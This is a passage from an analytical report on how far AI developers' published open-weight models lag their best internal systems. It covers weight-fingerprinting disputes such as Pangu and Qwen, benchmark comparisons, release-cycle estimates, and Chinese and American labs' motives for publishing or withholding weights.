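Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying it had developed the model in-house and trained it from scratch on Ascend hardware, The Decoder reported. The lab acknowledged using other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, and Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party was able to repeat the calculations.

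There are good reasons to doubt that a correlation of 0.927 proves Huawei copied Qwen's weights. Each curve has only one point per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so two smooth curves can correlate strongly by chance. Twelve models are also a small sample for judging how often that happens. Within the Qwen family, correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to variation among models that share training methods. Similar methods might therefore produce a high score without copied weights, and Huawei's use of outside code makes that explanation a little more plausible. Pangu also splits text into tokens differently from Qwen, which Yoon's team could explain only by guessing that Huawei had reset part of the model.

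However, all four curves matched closely, and the team found a similar match in the feed-forward layers, a separate part of the network. The evidence makes descent from Qwen a serious possibility but doesn't prove it. Huawei could strengthen its case by publishing saved copies of the model from early in training.

If Huawei is right, the release shows that the company's Ascend chips could support the whole training of a competitive model in 2025, but if HonestAGI is right, it shows only that Huawei could convert and retrain an existing model.

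### How reliable the newer tests are

More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face are listed without a parent model, so researchers have been building tools that look for one automatically. *modelDNA* combines four measures, including cosine similarity and the curves from the Pangu analysis. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that would take 15 gigabytes to download in full, and it gives no verdict when the evidence is weak.

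Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 published models and eight possible parents. It identified all 13 true parent-child pairs and raised no false alarms among 107 unrelated pairs. With so few cases, the real detection rate could be as low as about 80%, and the false alarm rate as high as about 3%. The developers of the test models had openly documented which parents they used. Someone trying to hide a model's origin could reorder or rotate its weights, which spoils a direct comparison. One of the four measures is meant to withstand this because it uses singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs and don't change under rotation. But Bin Adil and Aamir warn that deliberate evasion has defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust.

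Other methods compare models' internal behavior. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses patterns linked to refusing requests and reports identifying the parents of 76 derived models with high accuracy. Weight comparisons can't detect distillation, because distillation doesn't reuse the original model's weights.

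## The gap between the released model and the developer's best internal system

Comparing weights can help establish whether a company trained its published model itself, but not whether the company has a better one. In the chain R ≤ C ≤ D ≤ S, the question is how far D, the best system the developer could field, lies above C, the most that the published weights can do. D can be higher for three reasons:

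- A stronger product. The developer sells access to a better model but keeps its weights on its own servers.
- A successor. The developer has a finished or half-finished model that it hasn't released in any form.
- Heavier use. The developer's staff run a model, released or not, with more computing power and better tools than outsiders have.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) similarly distinguishes unreleased models from models that a company uses for its own AI research and other privileged work. A developer can sell a model to the public while also using it heavily internally, so counting only unreleased models would miss part of the developer's advantage.

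### Open and closed models from one developer

Some companies publish their weaker models and sell access to better ones, so outsiders can score both. The table uses the general index from Artificial Analysis, which combines nine or ten tests, mostly of office work, coding and science. The firm makes the index harder from time to time, so scores are comparable only within a row. For example, Google's open Gemma 4 31B scored 39 in April 2026 but 4 on the index's November version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B*.

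| Scored | Developer | Open model | Score | Closed model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 29 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking (January 2026) | 40 | 11 |
| April 2026 | Google | Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) | 39 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026) | 57 | 18 |
| August 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) | 52 | Qwen3.7-Max (earlier in 2026) | 47 | −5 |
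| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 12 | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 47 | 35 |
| November 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) | 20 | Qwen3.8-Max 0902 (September 2026) | 34 | 14 |

Much of the 35-point gap between OpenAI's models in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs gpt-oss-120b* is due to age, because the open model is eleven months older. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison because OpenAI released it two days after gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 140.8 and GPT-5 at 150.0 on its own index. OpenAI had already passed 140.8 with o3-mini on 31 January 2025, so gpt-oss-120b was about six months behind the company's closed models at release. The margin of error is wide, though, and gpt-oss-120b's true score could be as high as 148, slightly above Epoch AI's estimate for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

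OpenAI chose to publish a fairly small model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 13 times as much computation to train as that model, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Size probably explains much of Google's gap too, because Gemma 4 31B has only 31 billion weights. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Gemma 39 points in early April. Later that month, *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 57, Kimi K2.6 at 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. Kimi and DeepSeek, both Chinese open models, were therefore much closer to Google's best product than Google's own open model was.

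The gap between Alibaba's open and closed models has changed several times. On Epoch AI's index, the closed Qwen3-Max of September 2025 scored 144.9, slightly below the 145.8 of the open Qwen3-235B from July. That comparison may have hidden an advantage for the closed model, because it used a version of Qwen3-Max without long reasoning and an open model that did reason. By January 2026 Alibaba had a reasoning version of Qwen3-Max, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026) placed it 11 points above Qwen3-235B. It still scored below three open models from other Chinese companies, DeepSeek V3.2 (42), GLM-4.7 (42) and Kimi K2.5 (47).

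*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* recounts that in August Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first model in its top tier that anyone could download. It scored 58, and even the small Qwen3.8-27B beat Alibaba's previous closed flagship. For a few weeks the gap between Alibaba's open and closed models almost disappeared. But the downloadable version handles only text, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* lists a limit of 262,000 tokens, while the version Alibaba sells through its API accepts images, video and up to a million tokens. Qwen3.8-Max ranked second on a public leaderboard for vision, but an evaluator who had only the weights could not have tested that ability.

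Alibaba then kept its September update closed. The update scores 34 points in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*, against 20 for the small open model in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. That 14-point difference overstates the gap between Alibaba's open and closed models because its strongest open model, the August version of Qwen3.8-Max, had scored six points more than the small one. On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, again without releasing the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). It has 2.4 trillion weights, the same number as Qwen3.8-Max. It could be a further-trained version of the same network, but outsiders can't compare the files to find out.

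Analysts can test every model a company sells and use the best score as a lower bound on its capabilities. This keeps them from underestimating a company that sells a stronger model than the one it releases openly. The method works for a company whose main models are all closed, such as ByteDance with its Doubao series, but it doesn't reveal models that the company hasn't put on sale.

### Estimating the lead of an unreleased successor

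A developer's release schedule gives a rough idea of how far its internal work runs ahead. Suppose the developer improves its best internal system steadily, releases a model d months after finishing it, and makes a new release every Δ months. If the latest release was s months ago, the developer finished that model d + s months ago and has been improving on it ever since. The public model therefore trails internal progress by

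gap = d + s, with s running from 0 to Δ

If a developer releases each model d months after finishing it and makes a release every Δ months, the gap grows from d months just after a release to d + Δ just before the next, and averages d + Δ/2. With a one-month delay and a release every three months, the gap runs from 1 to 4 months and averages 2.5.

Three months is a realistic release interval for Moonshot. It released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, followed by K2.5, K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro at intervals of 82, 83, 87 and 99 days. Z.ai has been faster, averaging 64 days between releases from GLM-4.6 in September 2025 to GLM-5.3 in August 2026. With the same one-month delay, its average gap would be about two months. DeepSeek took 144 days to go from V3.2 to V4, so its gap could have been almost six months just before V4 came out.

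The delay d is harder to estimate, and one month is only an assumption. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before its public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck writes that OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. That count starts with Q*, a forerunner that existed by November 2023, so it includes development time as well as the delay between finishing the model and releasing it. Buck thinks companies now release models fairly soon after training and testing them because competitors would overtake them if they waited.

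Steady progress is also a questionable assumption. Imagine that a developer has nothing better than its public model until the day it finishes the next one. For Δ − d months after each release, its lead is then zero. For the remaining d months it holds a complete successor, worth Δ months of progress. The average lead is

(d / Δ) × Δ = d

or one month instead of 2.5 in the example. Real companies probably fall between these two cases. Further training on an existing base, as with GLM-5.3, can produce usable improvements along the way. A new and larger base model may be of little use until the developer has post-trained it.

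Buck's post contains one of the few published estimates of an insider's advantage. The median guess is that joining a leading AI company would be worth about as much to Buck as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and company staff Buck asked gave similar answers. This figure matches the 2.5 months in the example only by coincidence. Buck was estimating how much a well-connected safety researcher would benefit from private information, much of it about how companies train models to behave safely. For capabilities alone, Buck considers the insider's head start small.

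### Moonshot's step from Kimi K2.6 to Kimi K3

Moonshot released K2.6 on 20 April 2026 and opened K3 as a service on 16 July. A day later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 on its index, 13 points more than K2.6. Comparing the two models' launch scores would understate the improvement as only three points, because K2.6 scored 54 on an easier version of the index when it came out (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K2.6*, 2026).

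On 15 July, an analyst judging Moonshot by its released models would have put it at 44, level with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The next day, Moonshot was comparable to GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The change was even larger on GDPval-AA, a test of realistic office work that rates models from head-to-head comparisons, where K2.6 was rated 1190 and K3 was rated 1668. On the usual scale for such ratings, a judge would prefer K3's work to K2.6's about 94% of the time.

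Thirteen points in 87 days is about 4.5 points a month. If Moonshot improved steadily and released its models after a one-month delay, the analyst's estimate was about 4.5 points too low just after K2.6 came out and 17 or 18 points too low just before K3 came out. The second error is larger than 13 points because Moonshot would already have spent a month improving on K3. If progress came in steps, the estimate was correct until the middle of June and 13 points too low from then on.

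The error was at least 13 points by 15 July, as both versions imply. They differ on the error in May, which outsiders had no way to check at the time. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and K2.6 has one trillion, so Moonshot must have trained a new base model, which makes a sudden jump more plausible than steady improvement. Moonshot may have had K3 ready for much longer than a month, in which case the analyst was badly wrong for most of the spring.

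The weights followed on 27 July, 11 days after the service opened. For someone who relies only on the downloaded weights, those 11 days add to the delay, so the range of 1 to 4 months becomes about 1.4 to 4.4, with an average of 2.9. The 11 days matter much less to someone who also tests the hosted model, as the British and American evaluators of K3 did.

### Unreleased systems that outsiders know about

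Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case of this gap. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) dates the model's internal use from late February 2026, before its restricted release in April. Buck notes that Anthropic published test results about a month after internal use began, which gave outsiders some idea of what the model could do.

Anthropic had Mythos Preview in house in February. In CAISI's tests, it was much better at attacking browser flaws than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic put on general sale months later. The release-cycle formula misses such cases because it assumes that every finished model is eventually released to the public.

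OpenAI had finished or nearly finished another such model, GPT-6.1 Astra, by September. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the company planned to release it in October but shelved it after it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. An outsider judging the company in October had only GPT-6 Astra to test. The shelved model may have been much more capable than GPT-6 Astra or only slightly so, and the alignment test results don't show which.

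Mathematicians could check the work of a different unreleased OpenAI model. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by the model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, Retraction Watch reported that month. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which implies some success on about 9% of them.

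Those manuscripts raise the lower bound on OpenAI's D in mathematics, even though nobody outside the company has run the model. They don't show what each proof cost or how good the model is at other work. By contrast, someone who judged OpenAI only by its product's ranking on the Artificial Analysis index could have concluded that the company was in third place and had little in reserve. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, quotes index scores of 64.6 for Claude Fable 5.2, 60.0 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 56.9 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

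FutureSearch also mentions an internal OpenAI model, in training since 28 August, that OpenAI had promoted as much stronger. It is unclear whether this model wrote the manuscripts. Companies tend to publicise unreleased systems that have done something impressive, and the press finds out about a few others. So a company that has announced nothing may still have a successor to its released model.

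Some strong models may never become products. One participant interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell only cheaper models distilled from it. The public model would then be weaker than the internal one, however quickly the company released it.

### More computing power and better tools

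Artificial Analysis tested GPT-5.6 Sol at several levels of reasoning effort, which gives some idea of what a company could gain by spending more on the same weights:

| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 33 | $0.26 |
| Medium | 39 | $0.50 |
| High | 42 | $0.81 |
| Extra high | 44 | $1.18 |
| Maximum | 47 | $1.99 |

Above the medium setting, each doubling of the cost added about four points. If that continued for two more doublings, to the equivalent of $8 a task, OpenAI could gain about eight more points. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. gpt-oss-120b*, the next OpenAI model scored 53, six points more than GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum. A company could therefore gain as much by spending more per task on a public model as from one new release. The gains might well flatten out sooner, though, and may be smaller on tasks whose answers can't be checked reliably.

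Outsiders with enough chips can also use more computing power to run an open-weight model, as Z.ai did when it gave Kimi K3 more time on hacking tasks. But they lack the developer's in-house agent software, its private training tasks, and any successor model that the developer could run with the same computing power.

Heavy internal use of a model can also help a developer finish the next one sooner. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal use as upstream of public products, because a company that uses its best system for AI research changes what it can release later and how soon. If this speeds up research, the gap in capability between a company's best internal system and its released model will grow, even if the internal system is always three months ahead.

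### What is known about Chinese laboratories

There is less evidence of this kind for Chinese companies. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at a Shanghai conference within days of K3's launch in July and opened it as a service on 2 August, so it had a working version about two weeks before that. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after announcing the model. Both delays are minimums, since the companies had presumably been running the models for some time before mentioning them. No known Chinese delay is close to GPT-4's six months, but outsiders are least likely to notice long delays.

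Chinese companies probably have less computing power available for heavy internal use of their models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Liang had a reason to stress to investors how much hardware he needed, and two years is far longer than any recent estimate of the lag between released models. Even if the true figure is several times higher than 5%, an American laboratory can more easily spare the computing power to run a very large model that it doesn't sell.

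Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said in January that the gap between Chinese and American models may not have narrowed. His company benefits when people think it is catching up, so the remark deserves some weight, but it isn't a measurement of the gap.

### Why the lag between released models says little about the internal lag

Suppose the best American internal systems are g_US months ahead of the best American releases, and the best Chinese internal systems are g_CN months ahead of the best Chinese releases. If both are in months of progress at the American frontier, then

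internal lag = released lag + g_US − g_CN

Tests of public models measure only the first term on the right. The table starts from a released lag of four months, Epoch AI's average for early 2026. Except where noted, it uses the release cycle from the earlier example.

| Situation | g_US | g_CN | Internal lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides at their average gap | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| A Chinese model has just come out, American gap average | 2.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
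| American models have just come out, a Chinese release is imminent | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| American companies hold finished models for seven months | 8.5 | 2.5 | 10 |

The same four-month lag between released models can therefore correspond to an internal lag of anywhere from one to ten months. Each row describes a plausible release practice, and better benchmarks would not narrow the range. The second row is especially relevant because analysts often measure the lag on the day a Chinese model comes out, when its developer has had the least time to build a better one. The internal lag would then tend to be a month or two longer than the published figure.

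Distillation is another reason to suspect a longer internal lag. Buck believes that developers of open-weight models have relied on it substantially. If so, their scores make their training methods look closer to the frontier than they are. Rivals can train on the answers of a model available through an API but not on those of a model used only internally, so distillation helps Chinese laboratories keep up with American products more than with American internal systems.

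The main argument for the opposite view is that competition may push American companies to release their best models within weeks, which would leave them little in reserve. A Chinese company that keeps its strongest model closed, or waits to publish it, could also be closer to them than its downloadable models suggest. The American lead is still probably somewhat longer internally than in public, because most of the documented unreleased systems are American and American companies have far more computing power. No one outside these companies has the data to measure the difference reliably.

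Buck expects the public gap to keep shrinking in the near term and thinks it may then widen if one company gets so far ahead that it can stay competitive without releasing its best model. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in the interview study, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. If American companies kept such models to themselves, Chinese open models could match every model sold in the United States while falling further behind the systems that American laboratories use internally.

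## Why developers publish weights or keep them back

Outsiders can't measure how far a company's best system is ahead of its released model, but they can ask what the company gains by publishing. A start-up that wants to be known for good models has a reason to publish its best one, while a company that depends on API fees has a reason to publish a weaker model and charge for access to its best one.

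### Reputation and trust

In a 2024 interview quoted in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earns respect. He also thought that keeping a model closed protects a company only briefly, because competitors catch up.

Respect among researchers helps a company hire. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in February 2024 that publishing Llama helped Meta recruit because people want to work on open systems that others will use widely.

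A weak release earns a developer little respect. Nathan Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that users concentrate on a handful of the most successful open models and hardly use most of the others. A developer seeking reputation therefore has to publish a very good model, though not necessarily its best. It is competing with other open models, so a company far ahead of those could keep a better one for itself.

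Z.ai, also known by its older name Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Cheung and Wang report that Li Zixuan, one of its product directors, said the success of DeepSeek R1 changed the leadership's mind. They saw that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API and partnerships. Li also cited distrust. American customers would not send their data to a Chinese company ("people just don't accept your API"), but they may accept weights that they can run on their own servers.

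Li said in AI Proem's December 2025 interview *Z.ai/ Zhipu* that large state-owned companies in China also want to run models on their own machines. But Zhipu could sell those companies a private copy, so distrust of the API is a better explanation for giving weights to customers than for publishing them.

### Help from outsiders

Developers also hope that outsiders will improve their models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. Kotasthane and colleagues cite the writer Kevin Xu, who thinks American labs each pay separately for the same work, while Chinese labs save money by building on each other's releases. Moonshot, for example, used DeepSeek's sparse attention in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

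A lab can use its rivals' releases without publishing any of its own. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, said in August 2025 that publishing weights does not improve the base model. In his view, it brings in customers, such as a start-up that builds a legal agent by training Kimi K2 further.

Publishing weights also helps Chinese chipmakers. Liang told investors in May 2026 that domestic products were rapidly eroding the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA, its programming software, although it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Cheung and Wang point out that when DeepSeek publishes its weights, Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to the actual model. They mainly need the model's design for this, so an older or less capable model with the same design would serve almost as well. The motive of helping chipmakers is therefore little guide to how good the published model will be.

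A developer that is short of chips can also publish its weights so that other companies can serve the model. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions a few days after it launched Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other hosts serve some of that demand.

Kotasthane and colleagues doubt that a shortage of chips explains much. Alibaba has more chips than any other Chinese company and also publishes the most models, while smaller start-ups have often tried to keep theirs closed. They also find that Chinese cloud providers have spare capacity. These are good reasons to reject the shortage as a general explanation, but it could still matter to Moonshot, which would have to pay to use another company's idle chips.

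### Cheaper inputs: Meta's case for Llama

Meta earns its money from advertising and uses language models inside its own apps. Zuckerberg wrote in an open letter in July 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue. If Llama became an industry standard, outside developers would make it more efficient to run, which would save Meta money. Meta had already saved billions by sharing its server designs, which suppliers then produced in volume. Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform, as Meta's apps depend on Apple's phones.

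The letter accompanied Llama 3.1 405B, which for a while matched the best closed model. In April 2025 Meta published two smaller Llama 4 models but kept back Behemoth, a larger model that it was still training and had used to teach the smaller ones. That July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights, and said it hoped to open later versions. In August Kotasthane and colleagues still listed Meta among the American providers of open models, but behind the Chinese ones.

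Meta was an advertising company throughout, so its source of income can't explain the change. Safety may be the reason, as Zuckerberg suggested. Or the original argument may have weakened, because by 2026 several Chinese companies were giving away strong models and Meta could get cheap inputs without publishing its own models.

### What publishing costs

Li told AI Proem that developers struggle to earn revenue from an open model because they have to compete on speed and stability with other companies that host the model. Zhipu responded by offering programmers a monthly subscription, which keeps customers longer than charging by the token.

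Chinese developers have less money to fall back on than American ones. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, written in spring 2026, estimated that Gulf investors had put about $100 million into Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. ChinaTalk thought Alibaba and Zhipu had recently launched closed models because they needed revenue. Baidu, whose chief executive had long praised closed models, published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025 but then kept Ernie 5.0 closed too.

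The trend did not last. Within five months DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba had all published the weights of leading models. Companies that need money evidently still have some choice, perhaps because the revenue they give up by publishing depends on what is already free. Yang made this argument in March 2024, before Moonshot published weights, saying that a company with a leading model would probably be irrational to give it away, but one that had fallen behind might as well publish, since few people would pay for its model anyway.

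Developers can also publish only part of a product. 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, calls this a common pattern. MiniMax published its video model H3, but some features that affect the quality of the finished video run only in its own cloud. Alibaba's open version of Qwen3.8-Max lacks the paid version's image input. The open version's licence also requires companies that sell model access or AI work assistants to get permission before commercial use if their group's revenue exceeds $50 million over twelve months. Alibaba had released many of its earlier Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence without such a condition.

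Developers also withhold weights because they fear copying. Moonshot and Z.ai each reused other Chinese labs' published designs within months. Keeping a model closed hides its design, but rivals can still train on its answers if the developer sells access. MiniMax kept its implementation of sparse attention private, possibly to protect its engineering.

Finally, releasing a model takes work, from preparing the files to helping outside software support it. Alibaba published Qwen3-Omni, which handles speech and video, but kept its successor, Qwen3.5-Omni, closed. It said this was because the Omni series was relatively unpopular on Hugging Face, according to Digital Today, citing the South China Morning Post. If that was the real reason, an evaluator of Alibaba's open models would find gaps in particular skills, such as understanding speech, but not necessarily in coding. But Alibaba also kept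 Qwen3.6-Plus, a coding model, closed the same week, so revenue probably played a part.

### Alibaba's changes of course

Alibaba sells both cloud computing and access to its models. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has argued that open models increase demand for AI and therefore for the computing Alibaba rents out. The company's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to September 2025, and Kotasthane and colleagues attribute part of that growth to developers who built on free Qwen models. But customers can also run Qwen on another company's servers instead of paying for Alibaba's API.

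For years Alibaba handled this conflict by publishing most Qwen models and keeping the largest ones, the Max series, closed. In September 2025 it launched Qwen3-Max, its first model with a trillion weights, and sold it only as a service. Cheung and Wang write that Chinese media reported a disagreement in January 2026 between the technical team, which wanted to publish the weights in full, and management, which cared more about API revenue.

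Lin Junyang, who led the Qwen team, resigned in March. Former members of Alibaba's model team had credited Lin and another leader, Zhou Chang, with the company's early commitment to open source, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*. But Lin may not have left over open weights. The news reports translated in Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* emphasise a reorganisation that split up the Qwen team and reduced his responsibilities, and they describe the argument over API revenue as one of several tensions. Cheung and Wang suggest that the dispute may have driven out Zhou Jingren, the technology chief of Alibaba Cloud. This seems mistaken, because CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) reports that Zhou took over the lab after Lin resigned.

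Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, promised staff on 5 March that the company would keep its open-source strategy. According to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, Alibaba then launched a series of closed models, including Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max, while publishing the weights of smaller models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. This did not break Wu's promise, because he had not said which models would be open.

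Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max on 13 August, 17 days after Moonshot published Kimi K3. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* interprets the release as Alibaba choosing influence over API profits, after other Chinese companies had won market share with cheap open models. Alibaba charged about $6 per million output tokens for the model, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. Alibaba may have published the model partly because a strong free alternative makes it harder for a closed competitor to keep its price that high.

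In November the company went back to a closed flagship, Qwen4-Max. In the company's charts, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, while the open model Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2, according to Stan. On DeepSWE, another coding test, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. An analyst shouldn't assume that a model is exceptional just because its developer keeps the weights.

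### ByteDance

ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed and sells them through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. It also has a popular Doubao app, so it needs the publicity from free downloads less than a start-up does. Its strategy put pressure on Alibaba, whose cloud business and Qwen app compete with ByteDance's. Stanford HAI lists ByteDance among the large Chinese companies that have also developed open models, but anyone who tested only those would miss the models its business depends on.

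### OpenAI's reasons for gpt-oss

By January 2025, OpenAI had not published the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. That month, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a public question-and-answer session that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new strategy was not its highest priority.

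When OpenAI released gpt-oss that August, it said the models would help people who could not use or afford a hosted service, including small organisations and developers in emerging markets. It also wanted people around the world to build on open models made in the United States. Beijing makes a very similar argument about national influence. OpenAI described gpt-oss as a complement to its API, and still recommended the API to developers who wanted image input or built-in tools.

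For these reasons, OpenAI needed to release a useful model, but not its best. Keeping the best one for the API also protected its income. The roughly six-month gap between gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI's closed models is therefore unsurprising.

### Beijing's reasons

The Chinese government encourages open weights partly because Chinese companies have less computing power than American ones. In 2025 the four biggest American technology firms invested $350 billion or more in AI, while comparable Chinese firms invested less than $40 billion, according to the USCC figures in Cheung and Wang's article. Foreign developers who improve Chinese models make up for a little of that difference, and the models give Chinese chipmakers widely used software to support.

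Beijing also wants influence in poorer countries. In July 2026, 29 countries joined a new AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, which promises them access to AI. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, presents open models as a way to close the "intelligence gap" and contrasts them with an "oligopoly" of closed Western systems. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of a model for Southeast Asian languages that Singapore's national AI programme built on Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt such models to accept Chinese technical standards along with them.

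Security is a further motive, though it is a better argument for having Chinese models than for publishing them worldwide. Chinese government offices, banks and the military can run downloaded models offline on classified data, and no foreign company can cut them off. They could do the same with weights delivered privately.

The state has encouraged companies but given them limited direct funding. Some provinces pay 20 to 50% of the cloud computing costs of training a model, according to Kotasthane and colleagues, but Stanford HAI finds that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state support. ChinaTalk doubts that Beijing would pay the billions needed to keep leading models open. Companies therefore need their own reasons to publish, within whatever security limits the government sets.

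A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing even the most advanced Chinese models changes little for China's security, because few people have the hardware to run them at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has the hardware, already has better models. That argument works only while Chinese models are behind. If a Chinese company took the lead, both the government and the company would have more to lose by publishing, and the best Chinese model could go unpublished when foreign analysts most wanted to test it.

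### What each motive predicts

The table shows what each motive predicts about the gap between a developer's published model and its best one.

| Motive | What the developer has reason to publish | Predicted gap | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and recruitment | its best model, or one that leads other open models | small | DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 |
| Customers who distrust its API | the model it wants them to buy | small | GLM-5.2, open three days after subscribers got it |
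| Outside improvement | a model good enough to attract developers | moderate | small Qwen models |
| Support for domestic chips | its current design, at any level of ability | no clear prediction | DeepSeek V4 |
| Cheaper inputs | a model good enough to become a standard | small at first, larger if others publish | Meta, from Llama 3.1 to Muse Spark |
| Cloud sales | a popular model that needs a lot of computing | small to moderate | Qwen3.8-Max |
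| National influence | a model good enough for foreign users to choose | moderate | gpt-oss, Chinese state policy |
| API revenue (withhold) | its second best | large | Qwen3-Max, Qwen4-Max, Doubao |
| Fear of copying (withhold) | an older or incomplete design | larger in design than in ability | MiniMax H3 |
| Cost of support (withhold) | the most popular sizes and types | depends on the skill | Qwen3.5-Omni |

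DeepSeek, Moonshot, ByteDance and OpenAI fit the pattern reasonably well. Moonshot is the most striking case, because it published Kimi K3.1 Pro after the model had outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a general index. Yang's 2024 argument would have favoured keeping such a strong model closed, although Claude Fable 5.2 soon scored higher.

Zhipu fits this pattern less well. It kept GLM-5-Turbo closed in the spring. In late November, Willison reports, it offered GLM-5.4 only to subscribers of its coding plan and promised to publish the weights after "safety hardening". Anyone who tested Zhipu's best open model at the end of November was therefore testing an older model than GLM-5.4. That gap will be temporary if Zhipu keeps its promise.

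Alibaba is the hardest case for the table. It had the same mix of cloud and API business when it withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, published those of Qwen3.8-Max and withheld those of Qwen4-Max. Competition from Kimi K3 might explain why it published a flagship's weights in August, but Moonshot published the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro only 12 days before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights. An analyst can use the table to explain either decision afterwards, by emphasizing cloud sales or API revenue, but could not have used it in October to predict which one Alibaba would make.

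Motives are therefore most useful for companies with one dominant source of income or a long record of consistent releases. An analyst can reasonably treat the newest open model from DeepSeek or Moonshot as close to the company's best finished product, but has to check what Alibaba is selling each time it releases a model. Motives don't show what any of these companies still has in training.

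## How release rules filter what outsiders see

A company's safety rules can stop it from publishing a model that it has strong commercial reasons to give away. DeepSeek set out such rules in December 2026. They are strictest for models that are good at hacking or other dangerous work, and those are the abilities foreign governments most want to measure.

### DeepSeek's policy

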